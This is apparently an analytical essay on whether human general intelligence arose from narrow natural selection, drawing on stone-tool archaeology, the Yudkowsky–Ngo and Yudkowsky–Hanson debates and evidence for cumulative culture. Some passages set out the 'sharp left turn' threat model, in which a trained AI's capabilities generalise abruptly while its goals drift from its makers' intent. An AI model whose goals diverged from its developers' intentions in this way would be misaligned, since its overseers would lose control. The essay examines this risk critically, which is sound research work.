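# What the archaeological record says about general capability arising from narrow selection

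## The argument and the evidence it appeals to

Hominins, the members of the human lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees, have made stone tools for at least 3.3 million years. For most of that time, there are very few kinds of surviving tool: sharp flakes, the lumps of stone they came from, and later the handaxe, a stone flaked on both faces to a planned and often symmetrical shape. The toolmakers' descendants worked out calculus and landed on the Moon. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as a precedent. They reason that natural selection favoured a few skills in our ancestors, such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and produced a mind that could also do physics. They argue that training an AI system on a few tasks may likewise produce abilities that nobody trained for.

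The best-known defenders of this reasoning are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the companion site to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humans with two specialists. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can go miles below the surface. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they built, although no hominin ever had more children because it was good at flying or deep diving.

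### Four premises

The conclusion is about machines and the evidence is about apes and stones, so a good deal has to hold in between. The argument needs four premises:

1. Narrow tasks: natural selection shaped hominins on a small range of tasks.
2. General result: humans are generally capable.
3. Evolved minds as the source: human generality comes from the evolved minds of individuals more than from the culture they inherit.
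4. Likeness to machine training: training an AI system resembles natural selection closely enough for the lesson to carry over.

Premise 1 makes the history surprising. If hominins had been selected for solving hundreds of different kinds of problems, a general mind would be the expected result, and the history would not be a precedent for getting general capability from narrow training.

Premise 2 makes only the comparative claim that people can learn a far wider range of things than other animals can. This can be true even though humans lose to chess programs and, as the If Anyone Builds It page concedes, human intelligence is not universal.

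The dispute over premise 3 is about how much selection and cumulative culture each contributed to human achievements such as the moon rocket. Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could invent it alone. Building a moon rocket clearly required such knowledge, but it also required abilities that chimpanzees would lack even with a library. The dispute is also about whether selection supplied a domain-general ability, which serves many kinds of problem, or a set of domain-specific abilities that each serve only one. (Archaeologists separately disagree about when culture began to accumulate.) If inherited knowledge contributed most, a training run that imitated selection alone would leave out the main source of those achievements.

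The argument needs premise 4 to reach any conclusion about computers, because the other three premises cover only the history of one primate lineage.

### What "general" and "narrow" mean

General capability is the ability to learn and solve many kinds of problem, including new ones. It comes in degrees, and the test is how well something learns rather than how much it already knows. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with two newcomers to a town, one who memorises the route from her house to each shop she needs and another who studies a map. The first may well be quicker on her usual trips, but the second can find an address she has never visited and would have a head start in laying out the streets of another town.

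The same page applies the argument to machines. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used a more general method. Variants of it set new records in chess and learned Atari video games, but they could not do everyday tasks such as driving to a shop to buy milk.

Psychologists use a related term, far transfer, for improvement on tasks unlike those a person practised. An example would be someone who got better at planning a journey by practising making handaxes.

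Nobody has a mature theory of generality, as If Anyone Builds It admits. There is a formal definition, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They score an agent π by the sum

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

taken over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates it, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. No procedure can compute K in general, which means that nobody can work out the score for a *Homo erectus* or for a chatbot. The formula is useful here for another reason. Success in it is a single number, reward, and all the breadth lies in the range of environments.

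A narrow objective is a single measure of success, while narrow tasks are a small range of situations in which that measure applies. Koalas and rats are both selected for the same narrow objective, reproductive fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring an animal leaves. But koalas face a narrower range of tasks, since they live almost entirely in eucalyptus trees and eat the leaves, while rats live in places such as barns and sewers and eat whatever they find.

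One machine example is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, scored on its error in predicting the next word of a text. This objective is equally narrow whether the texts are all weather bulletins or most of the public internet. With weather bulletins the tasks are narrow too, but with internet text, predicting the next word can mean continuing a mathematical proof or a lovers' quarrel.

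"Selected for only one thing" can mean selected for a single objective or selected on a narrow set of tasks. Premise 1 is about tasks. Every organism, including bacteria, is selected for fitness, so a narrow objective cannot by itself explain why one lineage of apes developed general capability and the others did not.

### How machine training works

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, contains a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Gradient descent is a way of setting them. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, then calculates whether a tiny increase in each parameter would raise or lower that error, and how steeply. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L the error, ∇L the list of slopes and η the step size.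 Training repeats this step a great many times.

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output or takes an action, a person or an automatic check grades it, and the training program adjusts the system's parameters to make well-graded behaviour more likely. With neural networks, that adjustment is usually a gradient step, so reinforcement learning and gradient descent are compatible.

In machine learning, a system generalizes when it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. This is a much weaker property than general capability. A program that recognises cats in new photographs generalizes, even if it can do nothing else.

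*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the Yudkowsky and Soares site, states premise 4 explicitly. It says that the role of modern AI developers is "that of natural selection", rather than that of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. Quintin Pope's essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), which disputes the analogy, summarises it as one process building another. The slow outer process, natural selection or gradient descent, shapes a learner. The inner process is the learning or reasoning that the learner then does itself. Human thought and invention advanced faster than the selection that had built the human brain, and those who press the analogy expect something inside a trained network to outpace gradient descent in the same way.

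### From the first flakes to farming

Knapping is the shaping of stone by striking flakes from it, and archaeologists sort the early record largely by how people knapped. The Oldowan tradition consists of simple flakes and the cores they came from. The Acheulean tradition, which lasted roughly 1.5 million years, added handaxes and other large cutting tools. In later prepared-core methods, the best known of which is Levallois, the knapper first shapes the core so that one more blow will detach a flake of the intended form.

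Except for the conventional date for farming, the dates below come from a review by the Cambridge archaeologist Alastair Key, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026). The brain volumes are species averages that Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Hervé compiled from fossil skulls in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023). Living chimpanzees average 405 ml.

| Years ago | What appears | Likely makers | Average brain volume |
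|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Large flakes and pounding tools at Lomekwi 3, Kenya | *Kenyanthropus platyops* or *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 ml (*A. afarensis*) |
| 2.9 million | Oldowan | Early *Homo*, *Paranthropus*, perhaps late *Australopithecus* | 609 ml (*H. habilis*); 508 ml (*P. boisei*) |
| 1.76 million | Acheulean | *Homo erectus* in the broad sense | 825 ml (Kenyan fossils); 959 ml (Java and China) |
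| 320,000–280,000 | Levallois prepared cores | Later *Homo*, including early *H. sapiens* | 1,227 ml (*H. heidelbergensis*); 1,499 ml (Ice Age *H. sapiens*) |
| About 12,000–10,000 | Farming | *H. sapiens* | 1,330 ml (living people) |

The brain volumes are less precise than they look, because the average for *Homo habilis* comes from six skulls and those for *A. afarensis* and the Kenyan *H. erectus* from four each. A separate review, *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (2025), gives similar figures of about 500 to 750 ml for *H. habilis* and similar species, 900 to 1,150 ml for all but the earliest *H. erectus*, and about 1,350 ml for *H. sapiens*. So the broad increase is secure, but specialists still dispute what drove it and how steady it was.

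Matching brains to tools is harder still. Key counts up to 15 kinds of hominin that lived at some point during the Oldowan. At Nyayanga in Kenya, the oldest Oldowan site, the teeth found with the tools belong to *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed hominin that was not our ancestor.

Other technologies appeared in the gaps between the rows. By Key's account, hominins were making bone tools systematically by 1.5 million years ago and barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago. They certainly used fire by 780,000 years ago, perhaps much earlier, and wooden spears and digging sticks survive from at least 400,000 years ago. Knappers in South Africa were planning large flakes in a standard sequence about 900,000 years ago, long before the Levallois proper.

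Every starting date in the table is a minimum, because the oldest tool found is unlikely to be the oldest made. Until 2015 the oldest known flaked tools were 2.6 million years old; the finds at Lomekwi 3 then moved that date back by 700,000 years. Key also estimates the probable true starting dates statistically, by extrapolating from the spacing of the known sites. These estimates put the first flaked stone tools at about 3.89 million years ago and the first Acheulean tools at 1.82 million. Key warns that the early estimates are more precise than the underlying dates justify.

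Whether hominins kept making tools throughout or forgot how and started again matters for premise 1, because toolmaking could exert steady selection only on populations that kept doing it. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined the four visible gaps between the 91 reliably dated Oldowan sites in Africa, which last from about 90,000 to 180,000 years. For each gap, they tested whether the site on the far side was surprisingly distant in time, given the spacing of the nearest five or ten sites. None was, at the usual threshold of 0.05 (the smallest p-value was 0.07). From this result and earlier work on Lomekwi 3, they infer that toolmaking in Africa was unbroken from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago.

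That is a reasonable reading, though a test with five or ten points of comparison would miss many real breaks. Key and colleagues also allow that hominins might have lost the skill and reinvented it repeatedly, which would leave much the same pattern of dates. Single sites help a little, such as Namorotukunan, also in Kenya. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun and colleagues, 2025) dates three layers of tools there to 2.75, 2.60 and 2.44 million years ago, a span in which the local environment changed markedly.

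### What survives, and what archaeologists infer

Archaeologists can measure a stone tool and often work out the order of the blows that shaped it. Cut marks on animal bones show that somebody butchered the carcass with a flake. Hominin skeletons preserve the form of the hand, and a site's layers show its age and surroundings. The inside of a skull gives the approximate size and outer shape of the brain, measured either by sinking a cast in water or by CT scan. The two methods usually agree, but for one Javanese skullcap Tattersall and colleagues cite 870 ml by water and 959 ml by scan, a difference of about a tenth. Neither method shows how large the regions of the brain were or how densely neurons filled them, and the owner's body size is usually unknown too.

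"Neither brains nor behaviors appear in the fossil record", the anthropologist Dietrich Stout writes in *Tales of a Stone Age Neuroscientist* (2016), where he calls stone tools a keyhole view of our ancestors' lives. *What Early Sapiens Cognition Can Teach Us* (2020) describes the usual way to infer thought from artifacts, which is a kind of reverse engineering. Archaeologists reconstruct each step from fetching the raw material to using the finished object, then ask what memory or attention those steps required.

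*Building a bridge* (2014) sets out the steps in such a chain. An excavator starts with a broken piece of stone with traces of working, and argues from its weight, dimensions and wear that it was the tip of a composite spear. Experiments and comparisons with living peoples then suggest what the spear's makers had to do and know to produce it. Only then can anyone argue about the mental systems behind the work. Each step assumes that the one before it is right. As an illustration, if three such steps each had an 80% chance of being correct, the conclusion would hold about half the time.

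Researchers can test some of the links on living people by teaching volunteers to knap and scanning their brains. But the volunteers have present-day brains, as *From fossils to mind* (2023) points out, so it remains unclear what happened in the brain of a *Homo erectus* making a handaxe.

Preservation affects premise 1 most directly. Stone lasts and wood mostly rots, so a list of ancient tasks based on the finds will heavily over-represent tasks that involved stone. Chimpanzees use a variety of tools to get food, and Key thinks the earliest hominins probably did too, millions of years before the oldest surviving wooden artefact. The few sites older than two million years also probably miss much of the range of habitats in which early toolmakers lived, according to *Selective use of distant stone resources by the earliest Oldowan toolmakers* (2025).

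Premise 1 is also a claim about selection, not only about skill. A well-made handaxe is good evidence that somebody could make one, but concluding that skilled knappers raised more children than clumsy ones takes a further inference. There is hardly any genetic evidence to check that inference against because, as Key notes, ancient DNA from the relevant Stone Age populations is lacking.

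## The view that narrow selection found a general problem-solver

Human brains can do mathematics, but natural selection can hardly have favoured them for this ability, because people did no mathematics for nearly all of prehistory. Alfred Russel Wallace, who co-discovered natural selection, thought this was a serious problem for the theory.

### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at the idea of natural selection independently of Charles Darwin. At the end of an anonymous book review, *Sir Charles Lyell on Geological Climates and the Origin of Species* (1869), he asked how people had come by a brain "so far beyond the needs of its possessor". He gave the full argument in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870).

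Wallace reasoned that natural selection can make an animal only a little better than its rivals, since any further improvement brings no advantage in the struggle to survive. By his comparison of skulls, if an ape's brain averaged 10 units, the brains of the peoples he called savages averaged 26 and those of Europeans 32, and the few known prehistoric skulls were not much smaller than modern ones. He thought mathematical ability differed far more, by over a thousand to one between a good mathematician and someone from a tribe that counted only to three or five. He concluded that foragers had a brain that could do much more than they ever required of it.

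Wallace accepted that natural selection could have spread justice and benevolence, because they strengthened a tribe against its neighbours. But he could see no use in early human life for the abstract ideas of number and form that make arithmetic and geometry possible. He concluded that "a superior intelligence has guided the development of man", much as breeders had produced the London dray-horse. He added that the difficulties he had raised would remain even if this answer was wrong.

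Wallace's picture of foragers was badly prejudiced. He thought their hunting took no more ingenuity than a jaguar's, but the psychologist Steven Pinker has since argued that foraging demands a good deal of abstract reasoning. Wallace's point about prehistoric skulls has held up better. By Tattersall and colleagues' averages, Ice Age *Homo sapiens* already had larger brains than living people, so large brains existed long before algebra.

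The argument also assumes that evolution gives each species abilities "exactly proportionate" to its wants. Wallace applied this to hands as well as brains, but fingers that can aim a hammerstone can also hold a violin bow, so selection for the first skill supplies the second without further selection. The modern argument applies the same reasoning to minds, where selection for some skills would also supply others.

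### From handaxes to theorems

In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed the dangers of advanced AI with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than he was, in a long text conversation that Soares moderated. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present anything he wrote there as his main argument, because what he says depends on what the other person doubts. Each of his points is therefore best read as a reply to Ngo.

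Ngo had suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without acquiring any goals in the real world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo did not know what proving theorems requires, and so imagined mental abilities as more separate than they are. He said that people prove theorems by reusing their reasoning about "chipped handaxes and other humans", and that anyone who understood how they do it would find it more plausible that skill at theorems could extend to chipping handaxes and manipulating people.

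He gave the example that a system trained to drive red cars very well would also have the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two problems have so much in common. He also recalled an older argument of his that humans have a visual cortex for sight and a cerebellar cortex that helps coordinate movement, but no "Car Design Cortex". Since people can design cars, he argued, they must do it with brain machinery that evolved for something else.

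That last step is hard to dispute. The example of the red and blue cars is weaker evidence, because paint makes no difference to driving, while a flint and a theorem have almost nothing visible in common. The two sides disagree about whether knapping and mathematics share the parts that matter.

Yudkowsky suggests that the shared part is a kind of search, which he described to Ngo as looking for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. In symbols, the solver looks for an x that makes S(R(x)) large, where R(x) is the result of doing x and S is the score of that result. For a knapper, x might be a blow, R(x) the flake it would detach, and S the flake's usefulness. For a mathematician, x might be the next line of a proof. A mind has a general skill, rather than a narrow one that works only on flint, if it can learn a new R and S for each problem.

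When Ngo asked why selection, or gradient descent, would find a general problem-solver, Yudkowsky replied that a hard problem contains many subproblems, and that an optimiser will often find one coherent set of patterns that helps with all of them before it finds a separate solution to each. In 2022 he added that a false belief produces false predictions whatever the believer is trying to do, so very different tasks all push a learner towards accurate thinking. He also held that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated minds work at all, and that this is why humans can walk on the Moon.

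Yudkowsky also sketched a possible history for Ngo. Sexual selection for neatly chipped handaxes "or whatever" may have raised intelligence at first. Then outwitting other people became very valuable, which favoured an ability to model other minds. A creature with that ability can also model its own mind, and Yudkowsky suggested that this contributed greatly to making human intelligence general. Throughout, selection was for reproductive fitness on the same savannah. He told Ngo that people came to build nuclear power plants because the genes that helped with handaxes and scheming also gave them the ability to do that.

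This history does not fit premise 1 neatly. Someone who has to outwit rivals faces a new problem whenever the rivals invent something, so "outwit other humans" covers a very wide range of tasks even though the description is short.

Yudkowsky commented that chipping handaxes connects by default to taking over the world, on the condition that one learns to do it "in a very general way". As he pointed out, beavers build dams with specialised abilities instead, and no animal has ever smelted iron to make itself better claws, however useful those would be. Selection has produced specialists in almost every lineage, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of why it produced a generalist in ours.

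### Capability as an attractor

Soares put the argument in a broader form in 2022. He noted that humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. He expects that some AI system will likewise master fields such as physics and bioengineering, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats.

Soares argues that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", which learners can fall into from many different starting points. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons share a simple logical structure. He compares this structure to the laws of arithmetic, which are the same for everyone. In his view, a learner that absorbs enough of these lessons becomes good at things nobody trained it to do. The prospect alarms him because he thinks nothing comparable pulls a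 system's goals towards the ones its makers intended. The explanation works best where training is varied, since a single task may teach only skills specific to that task.

Soares also expects the change to be abrupt, and calls it a "sharp left turn". He argues that an AI would not have to redesign itself for this to happen, because humans outdid the other animals without being able to redesign their brains. As evidence he cites airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, on which humans with machines far exceed every other species, and he describes the curves as "sharply kinked". But people first flew in balloons in 1783, roughly 300,000 years after the earliest *Homo sapiens*, so these curves are very weak evidence about whether individual minds changed suddenly.

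Soares lists some replies he often hears: that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimiser, that humans may not have been far above the evolutionary trend, and that culture may have made the difference. He chooses not to argue with them there, but he names things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence and seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds with no sharp turn.

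Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky claims to have a finished theory of generality. They write that our ancestors were "somehow" selected to be good at solving problems. In If Anyone Builds It, the newcomer with the map has "mental gears" that she can reuse elsewhere, but the example does not explain why selection would favour map-readers over route-memorisers when the hardest engineering problem our ancestors faced was usually making a spear.

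### Ngo's objections

Ngo accepted much of this, but he thought that peculiarities of human evolution accounted for much of humans' general ability. One is what he called the genomic bottleneck. Genes do not carry what parents have learned, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch. Ngo argued, and Yudkowsky agreed, that individual humans would be much worse at novel tasks if the bottleneck had been looser.

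The point came up again when Yudkowsky made his remark about nuclear power. Ngo replied that the reasoning held only for creatures that have to keep learning new goals every generation. Yudkowsky did not follow ("Huh???"). Soares explained that Ngo meant the bottleneck, and they moved on without settling the question. It deserved more time. A neural network keeps its parameters from one training step to the next and never has to start again as a baby does, so if starting again made humans general, ordinary training lacks that cause.

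Yudkowsky had argued that people who do not know how mental abilities work will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo replied that the same ignorance can also lead people to lump abilities together. Yudkowsky also agreed with this, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any creature that can see can also hear.

An AI might lack skills that it never needed. Ngo imagined a system trained on experiments lasting hours or days, which reasons well in the short term but loses track of its reasoning over a month because it never learned to keep long-term memories. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the language model Transformer-XL. As he remembered it, the model was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo did not find this tenfold increase surprising.

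They also disagreed about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Yudkowsky conceded that it was "very unlike the way that natural selection built humans". He saw it as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that enlarging such models would not be enough to produce true general intelligence. Ngo thought the difference supported his side, since abilities that occur together in humans might occur separately in machines built another way. If GPT-3's training was as unlike natural selection as Yudkowsky conceded, premise 4 fails for GPT-3, and anyone who applies the argument to a later system has to show that its training is more like natural selection.

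In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had once found the human precedent fairly compelling. After looking into the details, he decided that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human leap, and that AI training would have no such shift. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have thresholds of its own, and that people expect its progress to be smooth only because they do not yet know how it will go. Ngo doubted there would be many such thresholds, because humans will fill in whatever AI cannot do. He argued that culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from.

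Handaxes came up again in that conversation when Ngo asked what a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence could do that GPT-3 could not. Yudkowsky suggested inventing a handaxe without ever having seen one. Ngo asked whether such people do invent handaxes. Yudkowsky did not insist that they do, but said that GPT-3 certainly could not. The same doubt applies to ancient knappers, most of whom could have copied a handaxe without being able to invent one.

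### One general method or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson had long raised a different objection. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could rapidly improve its own abilities and outpace everyone else. They disagreed partly about whether mental power comes from a few deep insights into the design of minds or from many small pieces. After they debated again, live, Hanson listed and answered six of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting deep insights in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011).

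| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Like marrying like, or some general feature of brain chemistry, could cause this without any difference in design |
| Human reasoning has many specific flaws | Brains trade accuracy for speed and cost, and the flaws may do little harm in real choices |
| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees | Humans accumulated insights through culture, with the help of language and free hands |
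| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | Neither can some humans, and nobody thinks that their brains have a different design |
| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in communication, and no change to the brain |
| Researchers who seek general AI concentrate on design | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

Hanson thinks broad ability comes mainly from a large store of content. He has also suggested how a collection of separate abilities could look general, by comparing brains with single-celled organisms. These organisms survive in varied places by making many more enzymes than they need in any one of them. Similarly, a brain with enough mental tools, and simple ways to connect them, might manage most tasks without one central method.

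Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that GPT-3 counted against Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many domains. GPT-3 generalised more than even Yudkowsky had predicted, and with a simpler design. Ngo agreed that it favoured Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But GPT-3 also learned from an enormous quantity of text, and Hanson thought a large store of content was what mattered.

Hanson's reply about chimpanzees matters most for the archaeology. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepted that the more credit for the moon landing goes to writing and large populations, the less is left for better brains. But he doubted that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from one brain to another would understand linear algebra even in a million years. He also noted that some humans probably cannot understand it either, so he usually credits our species with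 "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" rather than with general intelligence.

The same paper contains an argument based on the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking brought little benefit, mutations that let a brain do the same work with less energy should have led to smaller brains. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the benefit of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it used.

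Yudkowsky also argues from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years at 25 years each. Mutations with much smaller benefits would mostly have vanished. He infers that the fitness benefit of improvements to the hominin brain cannot have steadily declined as the brain evolved.

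This is a good argument that intelligence remained useful, but it doesn't show that the intelligence was general, because a growing collection of specialised mental tools would also need a bigger brain.

### What the view predicts

If selection did find a general problem-solver, whatever made hominins better at knapping should also have made them better at planning a hunt or reading a rival. But practising one skill need not improve the others. Selection for running might give a species better legs for jumping, but a person can run every day for years and still jump badly. So if people who learn to knap don't improve at unrelated tasks (far transfer), that is only weak evidence against the view. Evidence that the brain uses separate mechanisms for each task would count against it much more strongly.

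If this view is right, people with access to teaching should also develop skills well beyond what ancestral life required. They clearly do learn tasks that foragers never faced, such as programming a computer, and Yudkowsky calls it "amazing" that brains which evolved to make bows and arrows can do this. How amazing it is depends on how much reasoning it took to make bows and arrows, and Wallace's mistake about foragers is a reason not to underestimate that.

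The remaining prediction is that capability rises fast once it passes some threshold. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of "fast" for AI as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Fossils and stone tools cannot test a claim on that timescale, but they can help show whether toolmaking improved abruptly when brains changed, as one would expect if individual minds had crossed a threshold. Hanson expects a slower rise. In his account, whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but only made their capacity to do so grow faster.

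## The view that culture, not the individual mind, made humans general

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that humans overtook chimpanzees by accumulating insights through culture. Several anthropologists and psychologists have made a much fuller case for this, and if they are right, premise 3 is doubtful.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich notes that people live in an immense range of habitats yet have few genetic adaptations to any particular one. He thinks they can live almost anywhere because they inherit techniques that earlier generations slowly improved. He told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, that intelligence alone "isn't the whole story, or the most important part of the story".

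### Starving on King William Island

Henrich's favourite evidence is the fate of intelligent people who lack local knowledge. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe one case at length in *The cultural niche* (2011). Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short, the crew left the ships and tried to walk out. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, though lead from their tinned food may have contributed.

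The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". In winter they ate seals, which keep breathing holes open in the sea ice. A hunter had to find a hole under snow, because on bare ice the seal would hear his footsteps. He opened it, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler. Then he covered most of the hole again, hung a bit of down over the gap and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. His harpoon had a detachable head on a sinew line, so he could hold on to the seal while it tired. To survive the wait, he needed clothes made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewn with waterproof stitches.

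Franklin's men had about two years to work this out and did not. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen and his crew survived two winters on the same island from 1903. He took lessons from the Netsilik in sewing skin clothes, catching seals and driving dog sleds.

The comparison is a little imperfect, because 129 sailors might have gone hungry in the region even with every Netsilik skill. Boyd and colleagues themselves call it harsh and unproductive even by Arctic standards, and its people lived in small groups. But none of the sailors survived, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the region could have fed all of them.

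Watching the locals isn't always enough either. In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills led an expedition across Australia and ran out of food at Cooper's Creek on the way back. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers then made their own nardoo bread without the full preparation that makes the plant safe. They grew weaker while eating what seemed to be plenty, and Burke and Wills both died.

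Even people who grew up in a habitat can lose the means of living well in it. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older, knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, bows or fish spears. They remembered these tools and could have used them, but could not work out how to make them. In about 1862, Inuit migrants from Baffin Island arrived with all three. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their shrinking population began to grow.

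### Copying without understanding

Boyd and colleagues are responding to a rival explanation from the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker. On their account, other animals have mental mechanisms each suited to a particular task, while humans also evolved "improvisational intelligence", which lets them reason about cause and effect and invent solutions to new problems. Other people can then learn each invention without repeating the work of inventing it.

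People often can't explain why the inventions they use work, which is evidence against the view that inventions spread because people understand them. In Fiji, food taboos stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating several marine species that can carry dangerous toxins. The women agree on the taboos but give different reasons for them. Cooks in the Americas put chillies in meat dishes despite the burn and without knowing about microbes, and this probably protected people from food poisoning.

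Children seem inclined to learn this way. When an adult opens a puzzle box with some pointless extra steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. The chimpanzees open the box more efficiently, but a child who copies everything will also copy the steps that matter for reasons she can't see, such as those that remove the poison from a plant.

There is also a theoretical objection to the idea that copying is beneficial merely because it saves effort. Suppose that someone who works out a technique alone gains B but loses C in effort, so her net gain is B − C. A copier avoids that loss, but gains B only if the copied technique still suits conditions, which has probability q. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have recently tested the technique, so q is high and copying spreads. Then copiers start to copy other copiers, the information gets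 older and q falls. The spread stops when qB = B − C, at which point everyone does exactly as well as if nobody had ever copied anything.

Copying helps a population adapt only if it does more than save effort. Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways it could do so. People can learn for themselves when it is easy and copy when it is hard. They can copy a good design and make small improvements, which is much easier than inventing a bow from nothing. Or they can copy whoever is most successful. A hunter who copies the thickness, taper and sinew lashing of his uncle's better bow gets the benefit even if only the lashing matters and he never learns that.

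### Toddlers against apes

If humans were cleverer than apes in general, they should do better at every kind of mental task, but if they are especially good at learning from others, young children should be ahead mainly on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a suitable tool, and others were social, such as following someone's gaze.

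| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

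The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and got about twice as many of the social tasks right. Only 23% of the children managed to pull in a reward with a stick, compared with 74% of the chimpanzees.

About half of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from learning by demonstration, which had only three trials. Without it, the lead drops from 38 percentage points to 20. The two groups had equal overall scores on causality, but the children did better on all three causal tasks that called for a judgement before acting, and lost their lead only on the stick task. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctively human ability might therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example. That would be much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Henrich's.

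The subjects' ages also matter. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old, while the children were two and a half and had most of their mental development ahead of them. Herrmann and colleagues chose children that young so that schooling would not affect the results. But a human advantage in general learning might appear mainly as faster progress later, which a single test at that age would miss.

Henrich also cites contests that adult humans lose. Collins describes two in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, a review of the book. Trained chimpanzees are often better than people at recalling the order of digits that flash briefly on a screen, and they settle faster on the best strategy in a simple guessing game. Collins grants only for the sake of argument that humans don't dominate in raw brain power. He is right to be wary, because doing better on two narrow tests doesn't show greater raw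 brain power.

### Thinking skills as inventions

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the children's social skills evolved genetically. The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks culture supplied many of those skills as well. Her *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) begins with reading, which depends on specialised brain mechanisms. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for those mechanisms to have evolved genetically, so children acquire them from other people. Heyes argues that imitation, language and mindreading (working out what others think and want) are "cognitive gadgets" of the same kind, which cultural evolution has shaped and children pick up through social contact.

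Some of the evidence on mindreading comes from deaf people in Nicaragua. The first group to learn Nicaraguan Sign Language learned it when it had very few signs for mental states, and a second group learned it later, when it had more. Members of the first group were less likely to pass a test of understanding that someone else held a false belief, although they were ten years older and so had had longer to think about other minds. Twin studies also support the cultural view, since identical twins at age five are no more alike in mindreading than fraternal twins.

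For imitation, Heyes cites a large study in which newborns failed to copy any of 11 gestures. Adults can also learn to imitate new things. People don't usually copy a robot's movements automatically, but after briefly making matching movements alongside one, they copy it as readily as they copy a person.

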